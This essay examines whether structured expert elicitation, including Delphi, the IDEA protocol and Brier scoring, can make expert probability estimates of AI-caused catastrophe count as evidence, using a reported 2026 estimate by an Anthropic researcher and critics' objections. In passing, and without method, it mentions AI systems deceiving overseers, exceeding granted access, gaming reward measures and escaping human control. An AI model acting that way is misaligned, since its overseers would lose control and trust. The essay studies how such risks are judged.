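# When structured expert opinion counts as evidence about AI risk

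## What structured expert elicitation is

Expert elicitation means collecting experts' judgements about an uncertain quantity or event through a planned and recorded procedure. Engineers, ecologists and health agencies use it when they lack the data to settle a question but cannot delay a decision. An elicitation is structured when its organisers fix the question, the choice of experts, the order of steps and the rule for combining answers in advance. Many claims about the size of the risk from advanced AI rest on expert belief, but few of the figures people cite come from structured elicitation.

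The best-known recent figure came from a post on X. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems act according to human goals and values), replied to a colleague who had just resigned over the dangers of AI. Hubinger agreed that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in Maxwell 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*). He considered the risk from existing models low. He worried about later systems that might improve themselves, and he thought Anthropic did not yet have a plan for them.

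Critics answered within days. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, complained that subjective hunches were being presented as objective statistics. ("P(doom)" is the industry's shorthand for the probability of doom.) Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign". Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that the public takes a percentage from an alignment scientist as an expert estimate, even though no field has a record of predicting such events. Some people who give numbers partly agree. According to Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton put the chance at 10–20% and told CNN that anyone offering such probabilities was "just making a wild guess".

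The figure also changed as others repeated it. Maxwell's opening paragraph added the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in the post, and Shendruk moved the deadline to 2030. Wright recalled that Hubinger had earlier put his "chance of existential risk from AI" at around 80%. The two estimates need not conflict, because existential risk can include outcomes that people survive, such as permanently losing control over society, and the earlier estimate had no ten-year limit.

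Hubinger reported a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. A credence by itself is a fact about the person who holds it, and it becomes evidence about AI only if people like Hubinger would tend to give higher numbers if the danger were real than if it were not. To judge that, a listener would want to know exactly which question he was answering and what his reasons were. It would help to have answers from other people who were chosen without regard to their conclusions and who answered before hearing his. The listener would also want some evidence that such people, or such a procedure, had produced accurate probabilities on earlier questions. Organisers can build most of this into an elicitation, but a record of accuracy is harder to supply because it requires questions with known answers.

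### No base rate and no tested theory

Analysts can estimate many risks without asking an expert for a bare probability. Aviation has more than a century of safety data, so an analyst can divide crashes by flights to get a base rate, the frequency of such events in the past. A tested theory may help when a simple count isn't enough. Forecasters use the physics of the atmosphere to calculate tomorrow's chance of rain, and Gold points out that during the Covid pandemic, epidemiologists could compare earlier outbreaks and reason from well-tested biological mechanisms.

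AI catastrophe has neither a usable record of past cases nor a usable theory. AI has caused no human extinctions so far, but any observer would find the same, since an extinction would leave nobody to count it. An analyst can look at a wider class of events, but the result depends on which class they choose. Species that met a more capable competitor suggest a high risk, while new technologies in general suggest a low one. Choosing between these classes is itself an expert judgement. A usable theory would have to predict how fast AI capabilities will grow, what goals trained systems will pursue and whether people could stop them. Some of its predictions would also need to have come true already.

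The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, observes that this is not a satisfactory tactic when the forecast is the death of all humans. Forecasting smaller harms partly avoids the problem, because time will test those forecasts. Harford describes a project involving Tetlock, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems estimate the probability of AI-caused disasters that kill anywhere from a thousand people to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. How much we can infer about the billion-death forecast from success on the smaller ones depends on whether the same causes drive both, and no tested theory settles that.

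Norman Dalkey was a researcher at the RAND Corporation, the American policy institute where the Delphi method began. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) sorts claims by the evidence behind them. Well-confirmed claims are "knowledge", claims with little or no evidence are "speculation", and the broad area of claims in between, which have some basis, is "opinion". Dalkey's methods were for opinion, and he thought it hard to say how useful refined speculation would be to a decision-maker. Much of the dispute over Hubinger's number is about whether it is opinion or speculation.

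### Opinions, surveys, elicitations and tournaments

News reports often print figures side by side that were produced in different ways. Scribner's article includes individual guesses as high as 99.99%, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. It also includes a bar chart, from MIT and the University of Queensland, in which experts put the likelihood of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5%. The chart doesn't show how the percentages were produced.

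Someone who volunteers an opinion chooses the wording and the timing. Nobody picked them from a list, and people with unremarkable views seldom post them.

An opinion survey puts the same written question to many people once. Baret, Révai and colleagues describe the standard form in a chapter on method for an OECD project on AI and human skills. Each expert fills in a questionnaire alone, and the organisers usually average the answers with equal weights and use the spread to show how much the experts disagree. Surveys can reach thousands of researchers, too many for a discussion group. But the respondents never hear one another's reasons, and the organisers may not find out if half the respondents misread the question.

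A structured elicitation involves fewer people and requires more from each. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, acknowledge that the field has no agreed definition and work with three conditions: more than one expert takes part, there is no free round-table discussion, and the questions have answers that someone could in principle check. They class anything looser as "simply unscientific". Nuclear regulators have used elicitation to estimate the consequences of reactor accidents, volcanologists to advise officials on Montserrat during the eruption that began there in 1995, and glaciologists to project how much melting ice sheets will add to sea level. In those fields, experts mostly supply missing values for physical models that have large parts supported by other evidence, whereas experts on AI catastrophe have no such model to complete.

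The organisers of a forecasting tournament set many questions with deadlines and collect probabilities so that they can score them as the outcomes arrive. Shendruk reports that the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity in late 2022, with 169 experts and forecasters. Its question about AI-caused extinction runs to 2100, so nobody can score those answers for decades, which makes the tournament closer to an elicitation on that question.

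### The Delphi method

In 1953 Dalkey and a RAND colleague, Olaf Helmer, introduced Delphi's defining feature, repeated rounds of questions with controlled feedback in between. *Delphi* (Dalkey 1967) describes a typical exercise, which begins with a questionnaire asking for numbers, such as the date by which a technology will exist or the probability that it will exist by a given date. The experts answer separately, and none learns who said what. The answers are anonymous because psychologists had found that the committee member who talks most tends to steer the group, and that skill at steering has no significant correlation with competence on the problem.

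The organisers then send everyone a summary, normally the median and the range of the middle half of the answers, and invite revisions. The experts communicate only through these summaries, which keeps out the irrelevant and repetitive talk common in meetings. In later rounds, anyone whose answer is far from the median has to justify it. The organisers circulate the justifications, collect and circulate counter-arguments, and ask the experts to reconsider their answers again. An outlier may know something the others do not, and this step lets that person explain it. The median of the last round is the group's answer. Nobody presses for unanimity, and opinions normally still differ at the end, so dissenters have less reason to give way.

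RAND's own tests leave some doubt about how much these procedures add to a median of private guesses. In one experiment, ten graduate students in two groups of five answered twenty questions whose answers could be found in an almanac, half by questionnaire and half by structured discussion. The questionnaire median was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion group's consensus on 7. Dalkey did not consider this result statistically significant on its own. A separate study of short-range economic forecasts favoured Delphi more clearly. Delphi did better on 13 of 16 indices, and forecasters using whatever methods they liked did better on 2.

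An experiment in Dalkey's 1967 paper is less favorable to the Delphi method. One group of 23 people received feedback between rounds, while a control group of 11 reconsidered their answers without any. The control group's second answers were just as accurate, and its opinions converged about as much on all but two questions. The Delphi group's second-round ranges always fell within its first-round ranges, while the control group's did so 13 times out of 20. Dalkey could not tell whether information or social pressure had caused this difference. He wrote that for questions whose answers nobody can check, one can say only that opinions converge, so his findings don't justify treating agreement after a Delphi exercise on AI catastrophe as a sign of accuracy.

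Delphi also depends on experts revising their answers. Baret and colleagues used a modified version in which computer scientists judged whether AI could answer test questions written for humans. After the survey and a three-hour online meeting, the organisers invited the experts to change their ratings. None did, although they had repeatedly said at the meeting how they would change them. The recorded ratings were therefore from the first round, and the organisers had to supplement them with an account of the discussion.

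### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) grew out of Australian government requests for better biosecurity advice. As in Delphi, experts answer privately, but they hold one open discussion between two rounds of estimates. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, gives step-by-step instructions. Much of the work comes before anyone gives an estimate. The organisers write questions that specify time, place and units, and have at least two specialists check the drafts for ambiguity. They also recruit ten to twenty people with backgrounds and specialisms as varied as they can find.

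In the investigate step, each expert studies the questions and gives a private first estimate. Experts may consult anyone except one another. Hanea and colleagues note that all the established protocols require private first answers, to guard against groupthink and deference to dominant personalities. For a one-off event, the expert gives first the lowest plausible probability, then the highest, then a best guess. Naming the extremes first makes the expert think about how things could turn out either way and prevents anchoring, the tendency to stick close to whatever number came to mind first. The organisers also hold back background data until after this round to prevent anchoring.

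For a question about a quantity, the expert also states how confident they are that the true value lies between their bounds. Experts choose different levels of confidence, so the analyst stretches or shrinks their bounds to a common level, often 80%, before comparing them. Suppose an expert's best guess is 10, their lower bound is 6 and their stated confidence is 60%. The lower bound adjusted to 80% is 10 − (10 − 6) × 80/60, or about 4.7.

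The discuss step opens with a graph of everyone's estimates, labelled by codename. A facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value high or low. The discussion is meant to expose different readings of the question and share evidence, not to reach a consensus. In the estimate step, the experts answer again, privately and anonymously, so that nobody has to defend an earlier position or go along with the group. Comparing the estimates from before and after the discussion shows what it changed.

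The last step, aggregate, combines the second-round answers by a fixed rule, usually the arithmetic mean, so that neither the organisers nor the most persuasive expert decides the result. Hemming and colleagues want the individual answers published next to the mean so that readers can see any disagreement. Baret and colleagues describe a variant that adds seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know, and gives more weight to experts who do well on them, as in the risk analyst Roger Cooke's scoring method.

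In one worked example in the guide, participants estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a section of the Great Barrier Reef. The first-round mean was 10.16 because one participant gave a far higher figure than the rest, who all answered 0.50 or less. After discussion, three people revised their estimates and the mean fell to 0.32, closer to the true value of 0.14. Most of this improvement came from correcting the single outlier, and a median would have been at or below 0.50 from the start.

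The broader evidence is favourable but has gaps. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018), a case study in natural resource management, found that pooled judgements almost always beat individual ones and that the discussion round improved both. But Hanea and colleagues know of no experiment large enough to compare the main protocols. They also list standard steps, such as training experts and the role of the facilitator, that rest more on good practice than on tests. They describe even the idea that asking for bounds improves the best guess as "a sensible but insufficiently tested intuition".

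### Credence, calibration and the Brier score

Experts can understand a probability as a frequency or as a degree of belief. "One in ten volcanoes in this state erupts within a year" is a frequency, and a long enough record would confirm or refute it. AI will cause human extinction once or never, so a probability for that event can only be a degree of belief. This makes ranges hard to interpret. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given his estimate as 10–25%. If there were an underlying frequency, the range could show where he expects it to lie. Hanea and colleagues warn that for a unique event, critics can object that the ends of the range have no operational definition. The researchers would still ask experts for bounds to help them think, but would use only the best guess in later calculations.

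Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is calibrated, events they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Ranges can be tested the same way. If an expert is 70% sure of each of ten intervals, about seven should contain the true value. Measuring calibration takes many answers, and a well-calibrated forecaster may still be unable to tell likely events from unlikely ones. For example, if a tenth of the events in a set occur, someone who answers 10% to every question is perfectly calibrated.

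The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, takes account of both. The score for a single forecast is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

A 10% forecast scores (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 if the event does not happen and (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 if it does. One heavy penalty does not show that the forecast was foolish, since events with a 10% chance sometimes occur. Over many events that happen one time in ten, a forecaster who always says 10% averages 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Always saying 0% would average 0.10, and always saying 30% would average 0.13. Forecasters therefore get their best (lowest) expected score by reporting what they believe.

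If Hubinger's forecast is treated as exactly 10%, it will score 0.01 if humanity still exists in September 2036. A forecast of 1% would score 0.0001, and a forecast of 0% would score a perfect 0. If humanity is extinct by then, Hubinger's score would be 0.81, but nobody would be alive to record it. Survivors who judged experts on this question alone would therefore always rank the lowest forecast best, however large the danger had been. Any test of expert judgement about AI catastrophe has to use other questions, whose outcomes people will be alive to see.

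## The case for expert judgement as evidence where there is no theory

Nobody can score a forecast of AI catastrophe in time for the score to be useful, so people who treat such forecasts as evidence need another reason to do so. Olaf Helmer, who developed the Delphi method with Dalkey, and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher offered one in the 1950s. They were writing about fields such as engineering and medicine, and applying their argument to AI extends it well beyond those fields.

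### Helmer and Rescher's argument

An astronomer who knows the laws of motion and the present positions of the Earth, Moon and Sun can work out the date of an eclipse. The same calculation explains a past eclipse or predicts a future one. Philosophers call this the covering-law model, because a general law covers the particular case. If the model applies to every field, people working in fields without such laws have no proper basis for prediction. Aligica (2003) argues in *Prediction, Explanation and the Epistemology of Future Studies* that the model has fatal weaknesses but still undermines the authority of people who study the future, long after the school of philosophy behind it lost its dominance.

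Helmer and Rescher (1959), in *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences*, accepted that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure in the exact sciences, but denied this for the inexact ones. Helmer-Hirschberg and Rescher (1960), RAND's edition of the same paper, counts engineering, medicine and most of the social sciences as inexact. If prediction has its own logic in these fields, researchers can develop methods for prediction alone. Helmer and Rescher recommended the systematic use of expert judgement, and also simulation, including games in which people act out a situation under set rules.

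Aligica and Herritt (2009), in *Epistemology, Social Technology, and Expert Judgement*, reduce Helmer's approach to four theses. The first is that researchers can treat the quasi-laws of the social sciences in the same way as the laws of physics. (A quasi-law is a generalisation that usually holds but has exceptions nobody can list in full, such as "large software projects finish late".) The second is that a prediction does not need a strict logical derivation. The third is that good explanations and good predictions have to meet different conditions. The fourth is that methods of foresight depend on the local, tacit and personal knowledge of experts.

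1. Fields without exact laws still contain quasi-laws.
2. A prediction can be well founded even if nobody can derive it from exact laws.
3. Experts in such fields hold background knowledge that no theory has captured, including a sense of when a quasi-law will fail.
4. Because of this knowledge, experts' predictions vary with the facts, so that experts predict an event more often when it is really coming than when it is not.
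5. Therefore, in a field without exact laws, experts' predictions are evidence about what will happen.

Premise 4 is not one of Helmer's four theses, but the conclusion does not follow without it. This is because people can know a great deal about a subject and still predict it no better than chance.

### Quasi-laws, prediction and unwritten knowledge

AI researchers have some quasi-laws. For example, larger models trained on more data usually perform better, and trained systems often find unintended ways to score well on the measure their developers reward. But these generalisations are about systems that people have built and watched. Nobody has seen a society try to control an AI system more capable than itself, so any quasi-law about how such attempts end would have no confirming cases. It is also hard to treat a quasi-law like a law of physics when the next case differs from the earlier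 ones in the respect that matters, as a far more capable system would.

The premise that prediction doesn't require exact laws is sound. Sailors relied on falling barometers to predict storms without being able to derive the weather from physics, and they had good reason to, because they had seen the mercury fall before many earlier storms. A prediction made without a law still needs some other link to the event, usually a record of past cases. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a law nor such a record.

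The best support for the claim about unwritten knowledge comes from climate science. *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* (2016), in the magazine *Resources*, says scientists rely on expert judgement constantly but find it somewhat embarrassing. Majszak and Jebeile (2023), in *Expert judgment in climate science*, show how much the field depends on it even though the physics is well tested. Modellers use judgement to decide which processes a model should include and which observations it should match, and to adjust the range of results when the available models are too few or too similar to cover what could happen. When experts estimated the future of the Atlantic circulation that carries heat northwards, they drew partly on "knowledge that is not explicit in the formal literature". Thompson, Frigg and Helgeson (2016), in *Expert judgment for climate change adaptation*, want expert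 judgement to play a central part in local climate projections because planners have accepted model output too uncritically.

Majszak and Jebeile find four ingredients in an expert's judgement. Theoretical knowledge can be found in textbooks. Tacit knowledge is know-how that researchers gain through long practice and share with colleagues but cannot fully put into words. Intuition also comes from experience but differs from person to person, and values affect which questions and outcomes an expert attends to. Eisbernd, a US Air Force major, was more enthusiastic about expert judgement in a much earlier study from the 1970s, *The Use of the Delphi Method Within the Defense Department*. Eisbernd held that expert judgement must substitute for physical laws in the inexact sciences, and that the mind can weigh many fragments of information subconsciously and efficiently.

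If experts cannot fully explain how they reach a judgement, a listener cannot check it by following their reasoning. Majszak and Jebeile point out that scientists have the same difficulty with computer simulations, which run through millions of steps that nobody can follow. Scientists trust simulations and instruments after testing them against known results and comparing them with independent simulations and instruments. *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* similarly treats the human mind as an instrument for measuring the probability of essentially unique events, such as the outbreak of a war. The comparison is fair, but nobody should rely on an instrument that has never been tested on similar cases.

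AI researchers surely have tacit knowledge. Someone who has trained many models may sense that a result is suspicious before they can say why. It is much less clear that this person has tacit knowledge of how governments, armies and rival companies would behave in a crisis, and a forecast of extinction depends on their behaviour too.

Majszak and Jebeile reject the pessimistic view that expert judgement is only a last resort. Being a last resort would be a poor justification for relying on it, since needing an answer does not make anyone's answer accurate. They base their case on the competence of individual experts, and say that each successful judgement is a reason to trust the next. However, they count a judgement as successful if it answers the question in line with the expert's current knowledge, even if it is not objectively true. Experts could meet that standard for decades without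 making an accurate prediction, so it cannot establish premise 4.

### The likelihood ratio

Evidence for a claim is anything more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves things as they were. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives the size of the change:

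odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 1% chance that some danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 99. A panel of experts then warns of the danger. The listener believes the panel would be 90% likely to do so if the danger were real and 60% likely if it were not. The ratio of these two likelihoods is 90/60, or 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 99 and the probability rises to 1.5/100.5, about 1.5%. If the listener instead believed the panel would be only 10% likely to warn of a danger that was not real, the ratio would be 9, the odds would become 9 to 99, and the probability would rise to 9/108, about 8%.

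Counting cases gives the same results. Out of 10,000 cases with a 1% chance of danger, 100 are dangerous and 9,900 are safe. Both panels raise 90 true alarms, but the panel prone to false alarms also raises 5,940 false ones, while the more discriminating panel raises 990. The table also shows what the listener should conclude if the panel considers the matter and does not raise the alarm.

| Chance of an alarm if the danger is real | Chance of an alarm if it is not | Probability after an alarm | Probability after no alarm |
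|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 1.5% | 0.25% |
| 90% | 10% | 8.3% | 0.11% |

The two panels are equally good at recognising real danger. To judge how strongly a panel's opinion counts as evidence, a listener needs to know both whether the experts would speak up if AI were dangerous and whether they would stay quiet if it were safe. Reassurance from the panel that raises many false alarms is more informative than its alarms, because an alarm multiplies the odds of danger by only 1.5, while the absence of one divides them by 4.

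A speaker's motives also matter under this test. Shendruk suspects that someone is profiting from the hype whenever AI insiders warn of extinction. If insiders gain from warnings, they may give them whether or not the danger is real, and the ratio falls towards 1. A researcher's warning has a higher ratio if their employer would prefer the public to feel reassured and the researcher would have kept quiet about a weaker worry. Hubinger's post could fit either description, and we can't tell which from his job title alone.

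Experts usually give a number and not just an alarm. For a listener to move from 1% to 10% on hearing an expert say "10%", the expert would have to be eleven times as likely to give that answer if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not, because the odds must rise from 1:99 to 1:9. The listener's starting point also matters. Someone who began at 10% would move to about 14% after hearing from the panel with a ratio of 1.5, and to 50% after hearing from the one with a ratio of 9.

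All these percentages are assumptions. A listener could estimate a weather forecaster's ratio by counting how often the forecaster predicted rain on wet days and on dry ones. There is no comparable record for AI catastrophe, so the ratio is itself a judgement.

### Whether experts' predictions vary with the facts

Premise 4 is, in effect, that experts' predictions have a likelihood ratio different from 1. Research on professional judgement gives some reason to doubt that experience is enough. Statistical prediction rules are simple formulas that make a forecast from a few measured facts about a case. According to Bishop and Trout (2005), in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, these rules are at least as reliable as human experts on a wide variety of problems, and typically more reliable. They suggest that experts should sometimes defer to such rules.

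The experts who lost to these formulas had plenty of background knowledge, so such knowledge doesn't guarantee the best available prediction. But experts who predict less accurately than a formula can still provide evidence. If a doctor identifies 70% of the patients who will relapse and wrongly flags 30% of the others, the doctor's warning has a likelihood ratio above 2, even if a formula does better. A formula also can't replace experts on AI catastrophe, because researchers would need past cases with known outcomes to fit it, or at least to check it.

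Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, reviewed research on expert estimates of major accidents, which are also too rare for past statistics to be a good guide. They describe three advantages experts might have. Experts may hold private information, including information they cannot articulate. They may understand the causes at work, as an engineer understands why a bridge stands. Or they may be good at extrapolating from the past to the future, whatever the subject. Private information and skill at extrapolation are useful when historical data give some indication of what will happen, while an understanding of causes can help in new situations.

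These advantages are all weakest where relevant data are scarce and the causes are poorly understood. Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgement plausibly deserves special standing "only for well understood local causal mechanisms". By that standard, an AI researcher's judgement may deserve special standing on how a certain kind of training changes a model's behaviour, but hardly any on whether humanity will survive the century. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), similarly argue that trust in intuition should depend on whether the environment is predictable and whether people have had a chance to learn its regularities. Rescher himself returned to the limits of the argument in *Predicting the Future*, where he asks why people can predict in some areas and not in others. A general defence of expert prediction therefore cannot by itself show that AI catastrophe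 is one of the areas where prediction works.

Premise 4 is therefore well supported for some questions that AI experts answer and unproven for the largest one. Even so, the ratio would be exactly 1 only if experts were just as likely to be alarmed in a safe world as in a dangerous one, which would be odd if they pay any attention to how AI systems behave. Their alarm is more plausibly evidence of unknown and perhaps modest strength.

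### Evidence, credence and knowledge

People who argue about expert opinion on AI often confuse three claims. The weakest is that expert opinion is some evidence, which requires only a likelihood ratio other than 1. A stronger claim is that expert opinion warrants a particular credence, such as 10%, which requires a defensible starting probability, an estimate of the likelihood ratio, and some idea of how much the experts are repeating one another. The strongest is that people can know something about the danger because experts have told them.

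Testimony often provides knowledge. A patient can know that a bone is broken because a radiologist, who knows it is, says so. But no expert knows that AI will cause human extinction, and Hubinger did not claim to. In Dalkey's terms, experts can offer at most opinion on this question.

Philosophers of law have studied how a high probability can fall short of knowledge. Suppose 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and no record shows which one did not take part. Any prisoner picked at random is 99% likely to be guilty, yet many people think a court should not convict on that figure alone. *Explaining Evidential Asymmetries* discusses one explanation, called statistics-deficiency, which holds that statistical evidence may contribute to a rational credence but cannot justify full belief, amount to knowledge or entitle anyone to assert the claim outright. An expert's estimate of 10%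 has weaker support than the prisoner's 99%, which is at least based on a headcount.

These distinctions limit what each side can conclude. Critics who show that experts do not know AI is dangerous have not refuted the weaker claims, and people act on credence without knowledge whenever they insure a house that will probably never burn down. Even if expert alarm is evidence, it does not follow that the public should adopt the experts' probability. Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, distinguishes strong from weak deference to experts. Under strong deference, which the philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends, an authority's belief replaces the listener's own reasons. Ward argues that only weak deference is appropriate in court, or anywhere else that people have to justify their reliance on experts in public. Bayes' rule fits weak deference, since the expert's opinion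 changes the listener's probability without replacing the reasons behind it.

### Deferring for information and deferring for skill

In 2004 the philosopher Ned Hall pointed out that people defer to experts for two reasons. A "database expert" has more information than the listener, as when someone has seen a patient's test results and the listener has not. An "analyst expert" is better at judging what a given body of information implies, like a specialist who sees the same test results as the listener but interprets them better.

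A listener who fully trusts a database expert adopts the expert's credence in a claim. A listener who fully trusts an analyst expert adopts the expert's conditional credence, which is the credence the expert would have given the listener's evidence. If the listener knows something the analyst does not, the listener can therefore ask what the analyst would think after learning it.

Hubinger may be a database expert on how Anthropic's unreleased models behave, meaning that he has information about them that outsiders lack. Outsiders who defer to him for that reason could simply ask the company to publish its test results. Others may defer to him because they think he is unusually good at judging what those results imply about later and more powerful systems. Publication would not help them. They would need some sign of that skill, and there is no reason to expect the person with the most information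 to be the best at weighing it. An organiser could collect information from AI developers and ask generalist forecasters to use it to estimate the risk.

Rae and Alexander list advantages that experts can have, including private information, an understanding of causes and skill at extrapolation. Private information makes someone a database expert, while the other two are an analyst's skills. They cite the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's suggestion that experts on risk have an advantage because of what they know rather than how they think. If he is right, experts have little to offer once a question goes beyond their data, and may do worse than others by relying on familiar sources that no longer apply.

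*Deference for Bayesians*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example of accepting experts' information but not their weighing of it. During the Covid pandemic, some social science studies found that lockdowns had no effect. The essay argues that keeping people out of crowded pubs clearly reduces the chance of infection unless the germ theory of disease is wrong, so readers should presume that most of those studies were mistaken. Those readers would be using a tested theory to overrule the experts. Nobody has a similarly established theory of advanced AI, so someone who dismisses AI experts because their story sounds like science fiction has much weaker grounds for doing so.

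Information is harder to separate from skill when the knowledge is tacit. If researchers cannot say what they have noticed, nobody can pass it on to a better analyst, and a listener has to accept or reject the whole judgement. Organisers can reduce the problem by asking for reasons and observations alongside the number. But if Helmer was right about tacit knowledge, the written reasons will always be incomplete.

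### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think forecasts of AI extinction have no sound basis. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they object to governments using these forecasts. They accept forecasting as an academic exercise or an aid to private companies, and they do not object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events. But they argue that a state that limits people's freedom, for example by restricting the open release of AI models, must justify this without relying on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A forecaster's estimate of 10% does not meet that standard unless the forecaster can explain where the number came from.

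Narayanan and Kapoor say there are only three known ways to persuade a sceptic of a probability. The inductive way is to point to similar past events. This works very well for coin tosses and well enough for car insurance, where estimates might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers the insurer looks at. It is harder in politics. Before 2015 no country had left the euro, but an analyst could compare a Greek exit with past failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. They argue that induction fails for human extinction caused by AI, because the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass casualties give no quantitative guidance on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

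The deductive way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a trusted model. Scientists can do this for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any on record. They then use data from nuclear tests and some physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and destroy world agriculture. Some AI forecasters have tried something similar by assuming that human-level AI would need about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such assumptions far shakier than the ones about asteroids, and irrelevant to loss of control.

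That leaves subjective probability, which they describe as guessing. They argue that a forecaster who relies on judgement still needs an inductive or deductive basis and has only avoided stating it. They looked at the reasons participants gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament and found ordinary speculation. For example, an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and wipe out humanity by accident, or it might look for resources in space and leave people alone. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%.

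A good track record could in principle make up for missing reasons, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could show that a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who answer questions about different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know the true probabilities, but one never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts for the more accurate forecaster to be 95% likely to have the better Brier score. The forecasters' methods differ on only one event in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point, so luck on the other events far outweighs the difference.

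The trillion figure assumes that the forecasters are given different events. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical whenever the true probability was 1% or more, so luck on those questions would cancel out. With the other assumptions unchanged, the better forecaster would have about a 95% chance of the higher score after about 800 questions on which the two disagreed. Exaggeration of rare risks is therefore detectable, although 800 independent questions about rare events is a lot to require. The questions would also have to resemble AI catastrophe closely enough for forecasting skill to carry over, and the objection still holds on that point.

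Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be too high. People who believe AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in parts of the AI safety community a high number has become a sign of commitment. These people would be alarmed even if AI were safe, which would lower the likelihood ratio and weaken their alarm as evidence. But the ratio would fall to 1 only if their bias outweighed everything they observe.

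### Deciding without a number

The most common reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government which refuses to use a probability still has to act. Eisbernd had already argued that military planners cannot avoid forecasting and can only choose whether to do it openly, where others can examine it, or in one person's head. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit, and would prevent a loss of 100 units if the danger is real and achieve nothing if it is not. Judged by expected cost, the precaution is worth taking if the probability of danger is above 1%. A government that declines to take it acts as if the probability were lower, even if no official writes down a figure.

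Narayanan and Kapoor respond that governments should choose policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Officials can adopt such policies without settling the probability. But some policies are justified if the risk is 5% but not if it is 0.1%, and restrictions on AI development may be among them. For these, Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a principle about legitimate government, and someone could accept it without believing that unrestricted development is safe.

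They go further and say that restrictions are likely to increase existential risk, a claim they promise to defend in a later essay. A commenter on the essay asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts in this area are so unreliable, and whether policies should also be helpful on balance if the risk turns out to be high. Their claim is about what causes an event that has no base rate and no tested theory, so it needs the same kind of basis that they demand from everyone else.

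The people who insist that governments must decide have a gap of their own. The example of the precaution shows which probabilities would justify buying it, but not what the probability is. If experts' estimates lie on both sides of 1%, the government is no closer to a decision, and it cannot give the public a reason that it does not have. (Alternatives to a single probability may help here.)

### Partial models and observed behaviour

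Defenders of expert judgement can also argue that the estimates rest on some evidence. For a catastrophe to happen, developers would have to build sufficiently capable systems, those systems would have to pursue harmful goals or serve people who have them, and everyone else would have to fail to prevent it. Experts have evidence about some of these steps. They can follow trends in what models can do, and they can test whether models deceive their overseers or exceed the access they have been given. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that forecasters can earn trust by predicting AI milestones, such as results on capability tests or economic effects.

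A model of this kind is only as precise as its least certain step. Suppose experts agree that the chance of building sufficiently capable systems is between 80% and 90%, but that the chance of catastrophe once such systems exist could be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%. Multiplying the two gives a range of 0.08% to 18%. Better evidence about capabilities would hardly narrow this range, because nearly all the uncertainty is about whether catastrophe would follow. Forecasters should also allow for the possibility that the model has the wrong steps, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that the probability of this can't be calculated from the model itself.

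Observed behaviour can reduce the uncertainty about the later steps if its likelihood ratio differs from 1. A model's deception of its testers, for example, is evidence of danger only if developers would see it more often in the early stages of a dangerous development than on the way to systems that people eventually learn to control. Experts who have watched many such tests may be better than outsiders at telling these situations apart, which is the kind of skill Helmer and Rescher had in mind. But the evidence comes from existing systems and Hubinger's worry is about later ones, so the value of his judgement depends on how well he can extrapolate. Defenders of expert judgement have yet to show that anyone can do this reliably.

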